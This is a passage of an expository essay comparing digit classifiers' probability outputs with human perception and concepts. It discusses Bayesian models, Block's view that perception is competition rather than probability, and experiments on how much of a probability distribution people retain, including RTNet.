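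An experimenter chooses a set of numbers between 1 and 100, such as the odd numbers, and shows participants a few random members. Participants then rate how likely other numbers are to belong to the set. After seeing only 16, they gave fairly even ratings, slightly higher for nearby numbers, even numbers and powers of two. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave high ratings to other powers of two and ratings near zero to everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples.

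In the model, each of the 5,083 hypotheses is a set of numbers that the experimenter might have in mind. Some sets are defined mathematically, and others cover a range such as 15 to 24. If the examples come at random from a set with |h| members, the probability of any particular sequence of *n* examples is 1/|h|ⁿ. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so a single example, 16, is about eight times as probable if the set is the powers of two. All four examples together are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable. This preference for small sets, which Lucas calls the size principle, explains why people drop "even numbers" although it fits every example.

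To predict whether a new number belongs, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the sets that contain it. If "powers of two" and "even numbers" were the only hypotheses and had equal priors, the probability that 10 belongs would be 0.11 after the first example and about 0.0002 after all four. In the full model, many ranges also contain 16, which is why the ratings after one example are so uniform.

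Each concept in the model is a set that either contains 10 or doesn't. The graded ratings come entirely from uncertainty about which set the experimenter has in mind. This is evidence against the premise that a system can't be applying a concept if it outputs only graded numbers, at least if a concept is a rule for membership.

A classifier's 0.705 measures uncertainty of a different kind, about which label goes with this image. Training has already fixed in the network's weights how it treats every possible image, and none of the ten probabilities measures uncertainty about whether a figure with a bar counts as a 7. The Omniglot test requires both kinds of inference, since the reader has to estimate from one drawing how much a character can vary and then decide which of 20 figures fits. Evidence that people are roughly Bayesian about how far a new concept extends is therefore not yet evidence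 that they compute a posterior over the ten digits when they see a smudge.

### Same answers, different workings

A brain, a stroke model and a digit classifier could all reach the same answers by different means. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such systems, and Block explains them with Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level, the register does arithmetic. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents numbers and what steps it takes. One register might use decimal digits and carry from column to column, while another uses binary. The implementation level concerns the parts, such as gears in an old register and electronic components in a newer one. Two registers could produce the same sums with different algorithms and parts.

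Computing the posterior for a digit belongs to the computational level. The classifier computes it by adding up weighted pixel values, while a stroke model estimates how probable the image is given each digit and applies Bayes' rule. The proof that training favours the true posterior is also at the computational level, since it establishes which outputs are best but not the steps that lead to them. According to Block, many prominent Bayesians also place most of their models of people at this level and make no direct claim about the processes in a person's head.

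If people and a classifier gave the same probabilities for every smudged digit, that would not show that they recognise digits in the same way. Even agreement at the computational level would have to cover more than MNIST digits. Given a letter A, Bayes' rule over ten digits produces posteriors that sum to one, as a classifier's probabilities do. But a generative model computes the likelihoods first, and in a good model they would all be low, a sign that the figure might not be a digit. A stroke model and a classifier could therefore agree on nearly every digit and still differ in whether they can detect that the A might not be one.

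### Whether the brain contains the probabilities

On the realist reading, Bayesian models describe the lower levels as well, so the brain represents priors and likelihoods, and some process in it multiplies them. On the instrumentalist reading, people's judgments roughly match what Bayes' rule predicts, but the probabilities are part of the scientist's description, and the brain need not represent them.

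Block, who prefers the instrumentalist reading, discusses an argument for realism by the philosopher Michael Rescorla. People tend to see shaded objects as if the light came from above. Bayesian models treat this tendency as a prior, and experience can change it. The models also predict that people who spend time with objects in which stiffness goes with brightness will come to see stiff objects as brighter, and they do. Rescorla holds that the best explanation for such successful predictions is that the priors are real.

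Block isn't convinced, because a mechanism that produces the effects of a prior without representing one might also produce the effects of a changing prior. The argument therefore needs a comparison with other mechanisms. Exact Bayesian calculation would also take far too many steps for problems of the size that perception faces, so any brain that used Bayes' rule would have to approximate it. Block asks how approximately carrying out Bayesian inference differs from behaving roughly as if one were carrying it out.

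His most memorable example is a study of pea plants. The researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and the other with a fluctuating supply. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful, and more in the fluctuating pot when nutrients were scarce. A theory of risk predicts this, since a plant with too little to live on has more to gain from a variable supply. But pea plants have no nervous system, and nobody has found anything in them that represents how variable the supply is.

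The example shows that an organism can respond sensibly to uncertainty without representing it, so behaviour that fits Bayes' rule is weaker evidence for the realist reading. It does not show that people lack such representations, and a brain has many more ways of using them than a root does.

Such behaviour is also weak evidence because almost any behaviour fits some probabilistic model, as Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) argue in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*. Suppose a person reads our smudge as a 1. A modeller can explain this with a tripled prior for 1 and the original likelihoods. Equal priors would explain it equally well if her likelihoods were in the ratio 20.1 to 22.2 to 1. Both models give the same posteriors, so we can't tell from her answer which one describes her.

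Lippl and colleagues therefore propose two requirements for a representation to count as probabilistic. First, it must encode uncertainty in the same way whatever the source, whether the reader can't tell a 7 from a 1 because of a smudge, dim light or a very short glimpse. Second, it must make new tasks easier to learn. For example, if someone who has learned to name digits is then asked to bet on her answers, a representation of her uncertainty should help her learn to bet well. A pea plant's response to nutrients would presumably fail both requirements. Experiments are needed to determine whether people meet them.

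When Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier was given random noise, the highest number in its output averaged 0.91, so its numbers do not reflect every source of uncertainty. By the first requirement, it is doubtful that even a classifier represents probabilities in the full sense, although its output is a list of them.

### What the Bayesian reply achieves

The reply that the brain may also compute probabilities narrows the difference in format only if something in the brain corresponds to the network's ten numbers. Only the realist reading implies that something does. On the instrumentalist reading, a scientist can use the values 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035 to predict what a person will say, even if those values don't occur in the person's brain at any stage of recognition.

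Instrumentalists don't deny that the brain's activity is graded. Block describes neurons that respond most strongly to vertical lines and less strongly to tilted ones. So something graded probably comes before the judgment "it's a 7", even if it isn't a set of probabilities. The way neurons respond is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks graded scores set the classifier apart from people, whether or not Bayes' rule has anything to do with perception.

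The realist reading also creates a problem for the reply. On this reading, the brain represents likelihoods, which are information about what marks people make when they write a given digit. An ordinary digit classifier goes straight from the image to the posterior and has no separate likelihoods. So if the realist reading is right, people resemble the classifier in format but also have a generative model that it lacks. BPL shows that a detailed model of this kind makes it possible to divide a figure into strokes, draw a new figure and learn an unfamiliar character from a single example.

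If the realist reading is right, this difference is between people and networks that learn only to map images to labels. It doesn't apply to all neural networks, since some, such as diffusion models, generate images, and Feinman and Lake's hybrid uses neural networks inside a stroke model.

In the Omniglot test, BPL computes a graded score for each of the 20 candidates and picks the highest, just as a digit classifier does with its ten labels. If BPL comes closer to having a person's concept of a character, the reason must be what else it can do with that concept, rather than the form of its output. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that BPL still falls well short. It does not explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines or the optional bar on a 7, and they did not test whether it could use its concepts to explain anything or combine them into new ones.

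## Why a person sees one digit and not a spread of probabilities

In a 1955 study, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leigh Minturn used an ambiguous figure, an upright stroke with a curved line like a 3 just to its right. People read it as B among letters and as 13 among numbers. The figure fits both readings about equally well, so under Bayes' rule their probabilities would depend mostly on the context. In a row of letters, the posterior might be 0.9 for B and 0.1 for 13. But a reader sees a B, with no faint 13 mixed in.

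Block asks why perception doesn't seem probabilistic if it is. His main example is seeing vertical bars. Each neuron responds to a range of tilts, so vertical bars also substantially activate neurons that respond most strongly to lines tilted by as much as 30 degrees. If levels of activity stand for probabilities, the brain gives some probability to each of those tilts. Yet someone who looks straight at vertical bars in good light sees no tilt.

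If the brain first computes graded values for the possible digits, something must remove the alternatives before a person sees a 7. The classifier might lack whatever removes them.

### Sampling

On one view, the probabilities stay unconscious and the mind draws a random sample from them. A reader's visual system might compute a probability for each digit that our smudged 7 could be, but the reader would be conscious only of the digit drawn.

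Block discusses an experiment by Vul, Hanus and Kanwisher that supporters of this view often cite. Participants watched 26 letters appear one after another, each for 20 milliseconds, with gaps of 47 milliseconds, and had to identify the one with a circle around it. They made four guesses at the circled letter and earned more money for a correct first guess than for a correct later one. The extra guesses can reveal which letters were candidates besides the first choice. Vul and colleagues concluded that people's internal representations are graded, but that their responses and their conscious access are limited to single samples.

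Block objects that these participants were guessing. They saw 15 letters a second, which is very different from looking at a clear line, and ranking four letters by how likely they are to earn money takes deliberate thought. He argues that sampling models generally describe how people decide between categories that a task supplies, such as "tilted left" and "tilted right". But the sides of a computer screen look vertical even to someone who has no task and isn't attending to them.

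The number of samples is also a problem. If a single random sample determined what a person saw, our smudge, with its 0.26 for 1, would look like a 1 on about a quarter of glances. Block points out that illusions would then be widespread. If the mind drew many samples at each glance, some would be 1s and 9s, and we would still need to explain why the person doesn't see those too. The mind could keep only the most frequent digit, but then that rule, rather than the sampling, would explain why the person sees one digit.

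In *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, Gross mentions a related proposal, made with Jonathan Flombaum, which suggests that the brain makes a perceptual decision, going from probabilities to a single estimate, before the person experiences anything. This avoids placing the decision after the percept, but leaves open how the brain decides when nobody has asked a question.

Block's main objection is weaker for digits than for vertical lines. He believes that perception doesn't use concepts and that applying them is part of thought. But reading a figure as a 7 means choosing among ten learned categories, which is the kind of choice sampling models describe. A fluent reader doesn't need a question to prompt this choice, but she already has the categories. Sampling could therefore be part of how people read digits, even if it doesn't explain why a line looks vertical.

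### Competition

Block prefers to explain this by competition between groups of neurons. Groups that respond to incompatible things suppress one another, and only the winner becomes conscious. This explanation doesn't require a question or categories set in advance, so it can apply to seeing the sides of a computer screen.

The clearest case is binocular rivalry. If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, the viewer usually sees the face for a while, then the house, then the face again. The neurons responding to the image the viewer currently sees suppress those responding to the other image, but their response weakens with time (adaptation), and the suppressed neurons then take over.

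Competition can also end in a compromise. Nichols and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in an area of monkeys' brains that responds to motion. The monkeys perceived a direction in between the stimulated directions unless these differed by more than 140 degrees, in which case one suppressed the other completely. People who see a male face with one eye and a female face with the other sometimes see a single androgynous face, if the light and dark patches don't conflict. Block counts this as another way of producing a single winner, since the viewer sees neither of the original faces.

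People may even disregard the losing option when they judge how certain they are. Block cites recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, who judged whether noisy images showed faces or houses. Their choices depended on the strength of both the face and house signals, but their confidence depended only on the signal for the option they chose.

Some evidence that the brain represents probabilities also fits competition between neurons. Van Bergen and colleagues scanned the brains of people who were looking at tilted patterns and rotating a bar to match each one. The researchers used activity in early visual areas to calculate how uncertain the brain's information about the tilt was on each trial. When this uncertainty was high, people matched the tilt less precisely, even when the pattern was the same, and relied more on a habitual bias. Block replies that what the researchers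 call uncertainty could equally be the degree of competition between neurons. He compares competing neurons to wrestlers. The strongest will probably win, but nothing in the match has to represent that probability.

Gross thinks this reply fails whichever way Block develops it. If "degree of competition" enters the brain's calculations exactly as the probabilities did, Block has only renamed the probabilities. If it is something different, he needs to say what it is before anyone can compare the two accounts. An obvious candidate is how widely neurons respond to a given pattern, but in van Bergen and colleagues' experiment the estimated width of the response didn't predict how precise people were.

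Gross also questions the example of the vertical bars. A neuron that responds most strongly to a tilt of 30 degrees may also fire when the line is vertical, even if the brain assigns little probability to a 30-degree tilt. In the models he has in mind, the probabilities depend on the combined activity of many neurons, and the resulting range of likely tilts is narrower than the range any one neuron responds to. If so, vertical bars look vertical partly because the brain is nearly certain that they are.

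This answer works well for a clear line but not for the B that could be a 13. The evidence for that figure remains divided even after the brain has combined all of it, yet the reader sees one or the other. Something like competition seems necessary for such figures, whether or not the competing states are probabilities. But competition does not explain why the winning state is conscious. Block suggests that consciousness may require a certain strength of activity, or local circuits in which activity feeds back on itself, and he leaves the question to further research.

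### Confidence and blur

The philosopher John Morrison argues that the probabilities do appear in experience, because perceptual experiences themselves assign degrees of confidence. When someone sees a figure in the distance, her experience might assign a low confidence to its being her friend Isaac, and a higher one as he comes closer. On this view, the experience of seeing our smudge would assign a fairly high confidence to 7 and a lower one to 1.

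Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, replies that people can't have a degree of confidence until there is a question with possible answers. In one example, a person without her glasses looks at an optometrist's chart. She is very confident that she sees fuzzy black blobs on a white background, but her confidence is low when the optometrist asks whether the top blob is an E or an F. If he asked whether the letter had any curves, it might be high again. The chart looks the same to her throughout, so her confidence can change without any change in her experience.

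A person reading the smudge may likewise be certain that it is a digit, fairly sure that it is a 7 and quite unsure whether the writer put a bar through the stem. If her experience included a level of confidence for every possible answer, it would contain a huge number of them at each glance. If it included levels for only some answers, Morrison would need to explain which ones and why.

Denison thinks that precision describes uncertain experience better. Precision is how finely a person can tell apart similar things, such as an E and an F, or two shades of red. It is low when the chart is blurry, but low precision need not involve probabilities. To someone without her glasses, a crisp black dot can look exactly like a grey-edged smudge that she sees with her glasses on. The smudge's grey edge doesn't show where the smudge probably is, because the ink really is spread over the paper. Since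 the two experiences are the same, the blur around the dot can't by itself be an experience of probability either.

She also points out that blurry figures look different from ambiguous ones. A blurry letter looks like something between an E and an F, while the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, looks sharp and switches between two orientations. The B that could be a 13 is like the cube, and our smudge is more like the blurry letter. A classifier with labels for both readings might return 0.5 and 0.5 in either case, so its output would leave out a difference that is obvious to a person, although the hidden layers might still contain it.

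As Block objects, precision does not solve the original puzzle of why lines in good conditions don't look blurry. Denison's account of ambiguous figures also relies on competition to explain why people see only one interpretation at a time.

Siegel (2020), in *How can perceptual experiences explain uncertainty?*, describes and rejects a further argument of Morrison's. Suppose early visual processing contains degrees of confidence, and people's later behaviour depends on those same degrees. Morrison holds that experience must carry this information from one to the other, because information lost along the way can't return. If the information bypassed experience, experience would play no part in producing the behaviour, which he finds implausible.

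Some behaviour does depend on information about uncertainty. Walker and colleagues trained monkeys to sort tilted patterns into two groups with the same average tilt, one with a narrow range of tilts and the other with a wide range. When the patterns were faint, which made their tilt harder to judge, the monkeys' choices changed roughly as expected if the animals were taking the extra uncertainty into account.

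Siegel replies that experience and unconscious processes can both help explain what a person does. Experience might present a single tilt, while an unconscious state holds the information about how reliable that estimate is. People can also become uncertain without having an uncertain experience. In her example, a person's wrinkled hands suggest that he is over 40, but his hair suggests that he is younger. An observer can see both clearly and still not know his age. Similarly, a reader can clearly see a short top stroke and a long stem and be unsure whether the writer meant a 7 or a 1.

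### One world to act in

The philosopher Andy Clark argues that we perceive a single version of the world because an agent must settle on one in order to act. Clark supports predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions. On this view the brain's hypotheses are probabilistic, so he faces Block's puzzle too. *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate* (Nave, 2021) develops his answer.

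Another predictive-processing theorist, Jakob Hohwy, had suggested that the brain assumes in advance that only one object can be in a given place at a time. That would rule out seeing a face and a house together. But as Clark points out, it doesn't explain why the brain should settle on one when the evidence is evenly divided, instead of keeping both hypotheses at a probability of 0.5 each and waiting for more evidence. The need to act explains this, since a person can't split a movement 60/40 between throwing an apple and eating it.

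Nave finds a gap in this argument. The need to choose an action doesn't by itself require a definite view of the world, because people plan actions with probabilities all the time. She imagines someone who thinks that a mouldy apple has a 20% chance of making her ill and that she has a 5% chance of throwing it into the bin from her chair. That person can compare the two chances and decide to eat the apple. Casino owners and epidemiologists also use probabilities to decide what to do, but more carefully.

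Carrying out a movement doesn't require conscious vision either. Because of brain damage, a patient known as D.F. can't consciously see the shape of a slot in front of her, but she can post a letter through it when someone asks her to. She is much worse at preparing such actions for herself and at acting on what she saw a few moments ago.

Nave therefore makes a narrower claim, that conscious vision serves to choose among the particular movements a person can make from where they are at that moment. The decision to eat the apple can wait an hour while the person collects more evidence, but the right way to reach for it changes whenever the person or the apple moves. To reach for it, they need a single best guess about where it is now.

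Nave's account works better for apples than for digits. A person reading a house number has to go to one door, but she can stop and think first, and her immediate movements don't depend on whether the digit is a 7 or a 1. Perhaps she still sees a single digit because reading uses a visual system that people use mainly to move around. This is a reasonable extension of Nave's account, but the evidence about slots and apples doesn't establish it.

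### One digit without all its details

People also tend to overestimate how much they see. In one experiment, participants counting passes in a basketball video often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Nave describes another in which a face slowly changed its expression while people looked straight at it, and 85% of them missed the change. She also reproduces a photograph of a brick wall with a cigar sticking out of it. Most people don't notice the cigar until someone points it out.

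The philosopher Michael Madary takes results like these as support for probabilistic theories of the brain. He argues that if experience is indeterminate, it may reflect the probabilities behind it after all. Nave thinks that this confuses two claims. Experience is *univocal* if it presents one version of the world instead of several competing ones. It is *fully detailed* if it specifies every feature of what it presents. She accepts that experience is univocal but denies that it is fully detailed.

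Nave explains the missing detail by how the brain's model is organised. Its high levels represent whole objects and scenes, and its lower levels represent finer features. The brain may settle on "a brick wall" without settling on the texture of each brick. A viewer who needs the texture looks more closely and finds it, so it seems to have been there all along. Nave compares this to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever anyone opens the door to check.

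A person's task also affects what she sees in detail. Psychologists have studied this with large letters made of many small ones. People usually respond faster to the large letter, but in a reading context they recognise the small letters faster.

A person can see a 7 without seeing exactly how thick its stem is or whether its corner is rounded. They see a 7 with some details missing, not a mixture of a 7 and a 1, and a closer look could fill those details in. The classifier's output lists several competing digits and contains nothing about stems or corners, so it has no such details to fill in.

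### Uncertain experiences without probabilities

Siegel disagrees with the view that experience always presents a single version of the world. When a butterfly darts left and then right, the viewer gets conflicting cues over a second or two about where it is heading. A knuckleball, a baseball pitch that wobbles unpredictably, gives conflicting cues over a shorter time. Siegel thinks that such an experience may present several incompatible paths at once, each as a way things might be. She doesn't claim to have ruled out other descriptions, such as that the viewer just sees the ball change direction.

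Even if some experiences are uncertain in this way, Siegel argues that none is probabilistic. For belief, the maximum probability, 1, is complete certainty. It is hard to say what the maximum would be for how strongly something *seems* to be so, or whether a very vivid view of a cat would reach it. All probabilities also lie on one scale, so any two experiences would have to be comparable. There would have to be a fact, for example, about whether a bang seems more strongly to be present than a cat in poor light. Siegel suspects that these questions have no answers because nothing in experience corresponds to the numbers.

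If a reader's experience of the smudge included a probability of 0.705 for 7, it should be possible for that probability to be 0.72 instead. A slightly clearer image might well make the reader more willing to bet on 7, but it would do so by looking slightly clearer, and it isn't obvious what else about her experience would have to change.

Siegel also doubts that Block's puzzle needs a special solution. Much of what the visual system processes never reaches experience, so we have no strong reason to expect the probabilities to reach it. She seems right that probabilistic processing doesn't imply probabilistic experience. It is still reasonable to ask how the brain gets from probabilistic processing to a definite experience, especially when two readings of the same figure are equally well supported.

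### "But is it really a 7?"

The accounts so far concern what people see. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, tries to explain why people also feel that a figure must really be one thing or another. He imagines a factory where workers sort blue eggs, called "bleggs", from red cubes, called "rubes". Bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, but about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium. A worker who finds one of these may know its colour, shape, texture and contents, and that it glows in the dark, and still want to ask whether it is really a blegg.

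Yudkowsky traces this to the structure of the network that does the sorting. In one network, each unit stands for an observable property, and the units connect directly to one another. Once the worker has observed every property, no unit remains unsettled. In a second network, each property connects to a central unit that stands for the category. This design is faster and needs fewer connections, and he thinks it is a better, though still rough, model of the brain. Its central unit can still be more or less active after all the properties are known. He proposes that to a brain with this structure, the unsettled unit feels like a question about the object. He thinks people kept arguing about whether Pluto is a planet for the same reason, even though astronomers already knew its orbit, shape and mass.

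The question "is it really a 7?" often has an answer for a handwritten digit, because the writer meant a particular digit. But suppose a woman meant to write a 1, her pen slipped, and the result looks exactly like an ordinary 7. Someone who knows all this may still wonder whether the figure is a 7 or a badly written 1, though on Yudkowsky's account there is nothing more to find out.

His proposal is informal, and he reports no experiment that tests it. It also assumes that having the network feels like something. A digit classifier has ten output units, each of which gathers evidence for one category much as the central unit does. If that structure were enough to produce the feeling of an open question, an MNIST classifier would have the feeling whenever it processed a smudge. More plausibly, the structure would explain the form the feeling takes in a creature that already has feelings.

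### Adding a winner to a classifier

Engineers can add winner-takes-all competition to a classifier with very little work. One way is to let the ten outputs suppress one another over several rounds. In each round, every output loses a tenth of the sum of the other nine, and any output that would fall below zero becomes zero. For our smudge, the results are these:

| Round | 7 | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
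| Start | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.676 | 0.186 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.118 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.645 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0 | 0 |

After four rounds only the 7 is left, and further rounds change nothing. The MNIST image that was almost evenly split between 6 and 5 would need about 28 rounds. The time the network takes to settle therefore reflects how close the competition was, even though no unit represents that closeness as a number. Block has this kind of case in mind when he says that monitoring competition and monitoring uncertainty can be the same thing.

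Like a person, the modified classifier now ends up with one digit and no trace of the others, but nobody would conclude from this that it had begun to see anything. Its outputs also feed back on one another, which loosely meets one of the conditions Block suggests for consciousness. So if feedback matters for consciousness in the brain, it must be of a richer kind or combined with something else.

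Sampling is just as easy to copy, since a program can pick a label at random according to the probabilities. If people come to see one digit through either sampling or competition, removing the alternatives doesn't distinguish them from classifiers. They could still differ in that a person becomes conscious of the winning digit and a classifier, as far as anyone knows, doesn't. If Morrison is right that a person's experience is also graded, the difference in format is even smaller, and the remaining difference would be that the person has an experience.

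The accounts of Clark and Nave suggest a second difference between people and classifiers. A person's percept helps her decide what to do next, including where to look. If she can't tell whether a figure is a 7 or a 1, she can tilt the page or bring it closer. An MNIST classifier receives one fixed image and can't get another view. Engineers could reduce this difference by giving a network a camera and a policy for moving it, and they could do so without knowing whether the system had any experiences.

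Neither difference shows that the classifier lacks a concept. A reader who sees the ambiguous figure as a B still has the concept of 13, even though she does not see a 13. Having a concept must therefore consist in something other than what she sees at that moment, such as what she can do with 13 on other occasions.

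## How much of the probability distribution people can use

A person who sees our smudge as a 7 may have some idea of what else it could be. If someone tells her it isn't a 7, she will probably suggest a 1. Her decisions may therefore draw on more than the single digit she sees, and psychologists have designed experiments to measure how much more.

### The logic of a second choice

Suppose the smudge appears on a screen for only half a second, so the reader can't look again. She answers "7", and the experimenter tells her this is wrong and asks for another answer. If her brain has kept the whole list of probabilities, she can rule out 7 and choose the most probable remaining digit, which is 1, with a probability of 0.26. If the probabilities are accurate, she will be right 88% of the time, because 0.26 is 88% of the 0.295 that remains once 7 is ruled out. If her brain has kept only the 7,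 she has to guess among the other nine digits and will be right about 11% of the time.

Digits are awkward for this test, though, because a reader who kept only the answer 7 could still work out that 1 was the most likely alternative, knowing that 7s and 1s look alike. Colours largely avoid this problem. Yeon and Rahnev (2020) used them in the first of four experiments in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*.

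Thirty-two people saw a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. One colour filled 16 of the circles, and three other colours filled 11 each. In some blocks of trials, participants judged which of the four colours was most common. In other blocks, they chose between the most common colour and one of the others, and learned which two colours they were choosing between only after the circles had disappeared.

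Yeon and Rahnev compared two models of what information reaches the brain's decision-making circuits. Both assume that the circles produce a level of activity in the visual system for each colour. The most common colour tends to produce the highest level, but random noise sometimes makes another colour's level higher. In the population model, all four levels reach the decision-making circuits. In the summary model, only the highest level and its colour do.

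The models make different predictions only when noise has given a wrong colour the highest level and that colour isn't one of the two offered. In the population model, the person can then compare the levels for the two colours, and the right one is usually higher, whereas in the summary model she has to guess.

We can calculate the summary model's prediction for two options from people's accuracy with four, which was 69.2%. On the other 30.8% of trials, a wrong colour ranked first. That colour would not be one of the two options two-thirds of the time, and a guess would then be right half the time. This adds about 10.3 points, for a total of 79.5%. Yeon and Rahnev's fitted version of the model predicted 79.7%, and the population model predicted 84.2%. People's actual accuracy was 78.0%.

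The other three experiments varied the task. Ten people each did 3,000 trials of a version with six symbols, such as $ and %. Another ten saw the same symbols and had to give a second answer after some of their mistakes. In the last experiment, 11 people watched three sets of dots slide across one another in different directions and picked the direction with the most dots.

| Experiment | Response | People | Population model | Summary model |
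|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Choice between two | 78.0% | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Symbols | Choice between two | 71.6% | 77.5% | 70.1% |
| Symbols | Second answer after a mistake | 29.6% | 40.9% | 20.0% or 33.3% |
| Moving dots | Choice between two | 83.7% | 85.9% | 83.1% |

The summary model gives two predictions for second answers because it doesn't specify how people choose when they have no information to base a second answer on. A random choice among the five remaining symbols would be right 20% of the time. People might instead remember one place in the grid where they saw a different symbol, and name that symbol. Of the 42 symbols in the grid that differed from their first answer, 14 were the right second answer, so this strategy would succeed a third of the time.

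The population model predicted too high a score in every experiment. Yeon and Rahnev also tested intermediate models in the experiments with colours and symbols. In the two-highest model, for example, the two highest levels reach the decision-making circuits. The summary model fitted better than any of these.

Even the summary model keeps more than a label, because the level of activity gives some idea of how certain the answer is. A digit classifier that worked this way would print "7, 0.705" and discard the other nine numbers. Yeon and Rahnev accept that their model is probably too simple, since participants certainly knew which other colours were in the display.

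That last point also limits what we can conclude about digits from these results. All four colours were actually on the screen, and people had half a second to take in 49 circles, so someone who lost track of how many were green may have run out of attention. A smudged digit is a single figure, and the possibility that it is a 1 doesn't add another object to keep track of.

### When the task rewards keeping more

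In Yeon and Rahnev's colour experiment, the most common colour was always one of the options. Participants could do well by looking for that colour and ignoring the rest, so they had little reason to remember more. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) suspect that this explains the results. They argue that people's strategies are "resource-rational", meaning that people make an effort only when it improves their performance enough to be worth it. A participant might attend less to the other colours, or take them in and let the information fade.

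Lee and colleagues ran three new experiments with coloured circles, each with 30 students. To compare the models, they used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities that researchers adjust to fit the data, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to what people did. A lower AIC is better. The 2k term penalizes models with more adjustable quantities because they can fit a wider range of data. If two models have the same k and their AICs differ by d points, the model with the lower AIC makes the data e^(d/2) times as probable as the other does. A gap of 3 points corresponds to a factor of about 4.5, and researchers often treat smaller gaps as showing no clear preference. A gap of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 150.

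One phase of Lee and colleagues' first experiment closely followed Yeon and Rahnev's colour task. In the original, the summary model fit better than the population model by an average of 24.3 AIC points per person. In the new version, its lead was only 2.15 points. The two studies calculated AIC from somewhat different data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the new results no longer clearly favoured the summary model. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues mixed trials with two and four options at random, whereas Yeon and Rahnev kept them in separate blocks. Another phase added trials on which neither option was the most common colour, and the gaps between the models shrank further, to about one point.

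The second experiment used less equal numbers of circles in the four colours (20, 17, 9 and 3), and the two-highest model now fitted best. In the phase where the most common colour was always an option, it fitted better than the summary model by 8.0 points and the population model by 5.2. Keeping only the two most common colours was also nearly enough to do the task perfectly, since it would fail only when the two rarest colours appeared together as options, which never happened in that phase.

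In the third experiment the colours filled 23, 19, 6 and 1 circles, and in half of all trials people chose between the two rarest colours. This time the population model performed best, 27.6 points ahead of the two-highest model and 72.8 ahead of the summary model.

People can keep more than the top option when a task requires it, so the summary model does not describe a fixed limit. It is less clear why people kept more in these experiments, because Lee and colleagues changed the circles and the questions together. Telling a colour with six circles from one with a single circle is also much easier than telling 11 from 16, so some participants may just have noticed that one colour hardly appeared.

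Choices like these also can't show whether people keep anything like probabilities, because choosing between two colours only requires knowing which was more common. Someone who remembered just the order "white, blue, green, red" would give the same answers as someone whose brain had kept four exact levels. Similarly, a person who saw our smudge could remember that it was most likely a 7, then a 1, then a 9, with nothing in her memory corresponding to 0.705. Lee and colleagues note that the levels in their models have no units, so the success of the population model does not show that people represent probabilities in the strict mathematical sense.

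### Two answers to the same digit

In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev describe a larger experiment with MNIST digits, in which 60 people each completed 960 trials. On each trial, a digit from 1 to 8 appeared for 300 milliseconds under random pixel noise. The researchers left out 0 and 9 so that participants could rest one finger on each of eight keys. After pressing a key for the digit, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Half the trials had light noise and half had heavy noise, and the instructions alternated between answering as fast as possible and as accurately as possible.

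Everyone saw each of the 480 images twice. On average, people changed their answer for 36% of the images. This happened more often when the noise was heavy and when they were trying to be fast. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time, because the same pixels and weights always produce the same scores.

The 36% figure for changed answers doesn't show whether people draw a random sample from a list of probabilities. Sampling would produce such changes, and for our smudge two independent draws would disagree about 43% of the time. But a reader who always chose the most probable digit would also change her answer sometimes, because an ordinary fluctuation in how neurons respond or a lapse of attention can change which digit ranks highest.

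Rafiei and colleagues built a neural network, RTNet, that varies in a similar way. Each weight in RTNet is a bell curve, with a centre and a width that training adjusts, instead of the single number used in an ordinary network. To classify an image, RTNet draws a random number from each curve to use as the weight, then computes a value for each of the eight digits. It repeats this with newly drawn weights, adding the values for each digit to a running total, until one total reaches a threshold. That digit is the network's answer, and the number of rounds serves as its response time.

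Suppose 9 had been an option and each round gave our smudge exactly 0.705 for 7, 0.26 for 1 and 0.035 for 9. With a threshold of 3, the total for 7 would reach the threshold in the fifth round, at 3.525, when the total for 1 was only 1.3. A clean digit that received 0.98 per round would need four rounds. In practice the values vary from round to round, so 1 occasionally gets ahead early and reaches the threshold first. A higher threshold makes this less likely, because chance variations tend to cancel out over more rounds, but it also makes the program slower. People face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

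RTNet changed its answer on 20% of the repeated images, compared with 36% for people. Rafiei and colleagues didn't try to match the human figure, partly because some of the human variation comes from changes in attention and alertness that they had not modelled. They adjusted the noise in RTNet's images until it was right as often as people were, so its overall accuracy is not a prediction. How its behaviour varied from image to image is a better test. An individual participant's confidence ratings correlated with RTNet's about 65% as strongly as they did with the average ratings of the other participants. For response times, the figure was about 80%. Three other networks did worse on both measures.

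### Seven rules for confidence

Confidence ratings offer another way to find out how much of the distribution people use. A person's confidence that a digit is a 7 may depend only on the value for 7. If it also depends on how close the value for 1 was to the value for 7, at least two values must have reached the process that produces the rating.

Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, used the ratings from the digit experiment to test seven rules that people might follow. They could not read the relevant values directly from participants' brains, so they used RTNet's instead. Three rules use RTNet's running totals at the moment it answers, which the researchers call raw evidence. The other four use posterior probabilities. To calculate these, the researchers recorded RTNet's totals for 9,520 other digit images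 and fitted an eight-dimensional bell curve to the totals for each digit. They then used the curves as likelihoods in Bayes' rule, with equal priors.

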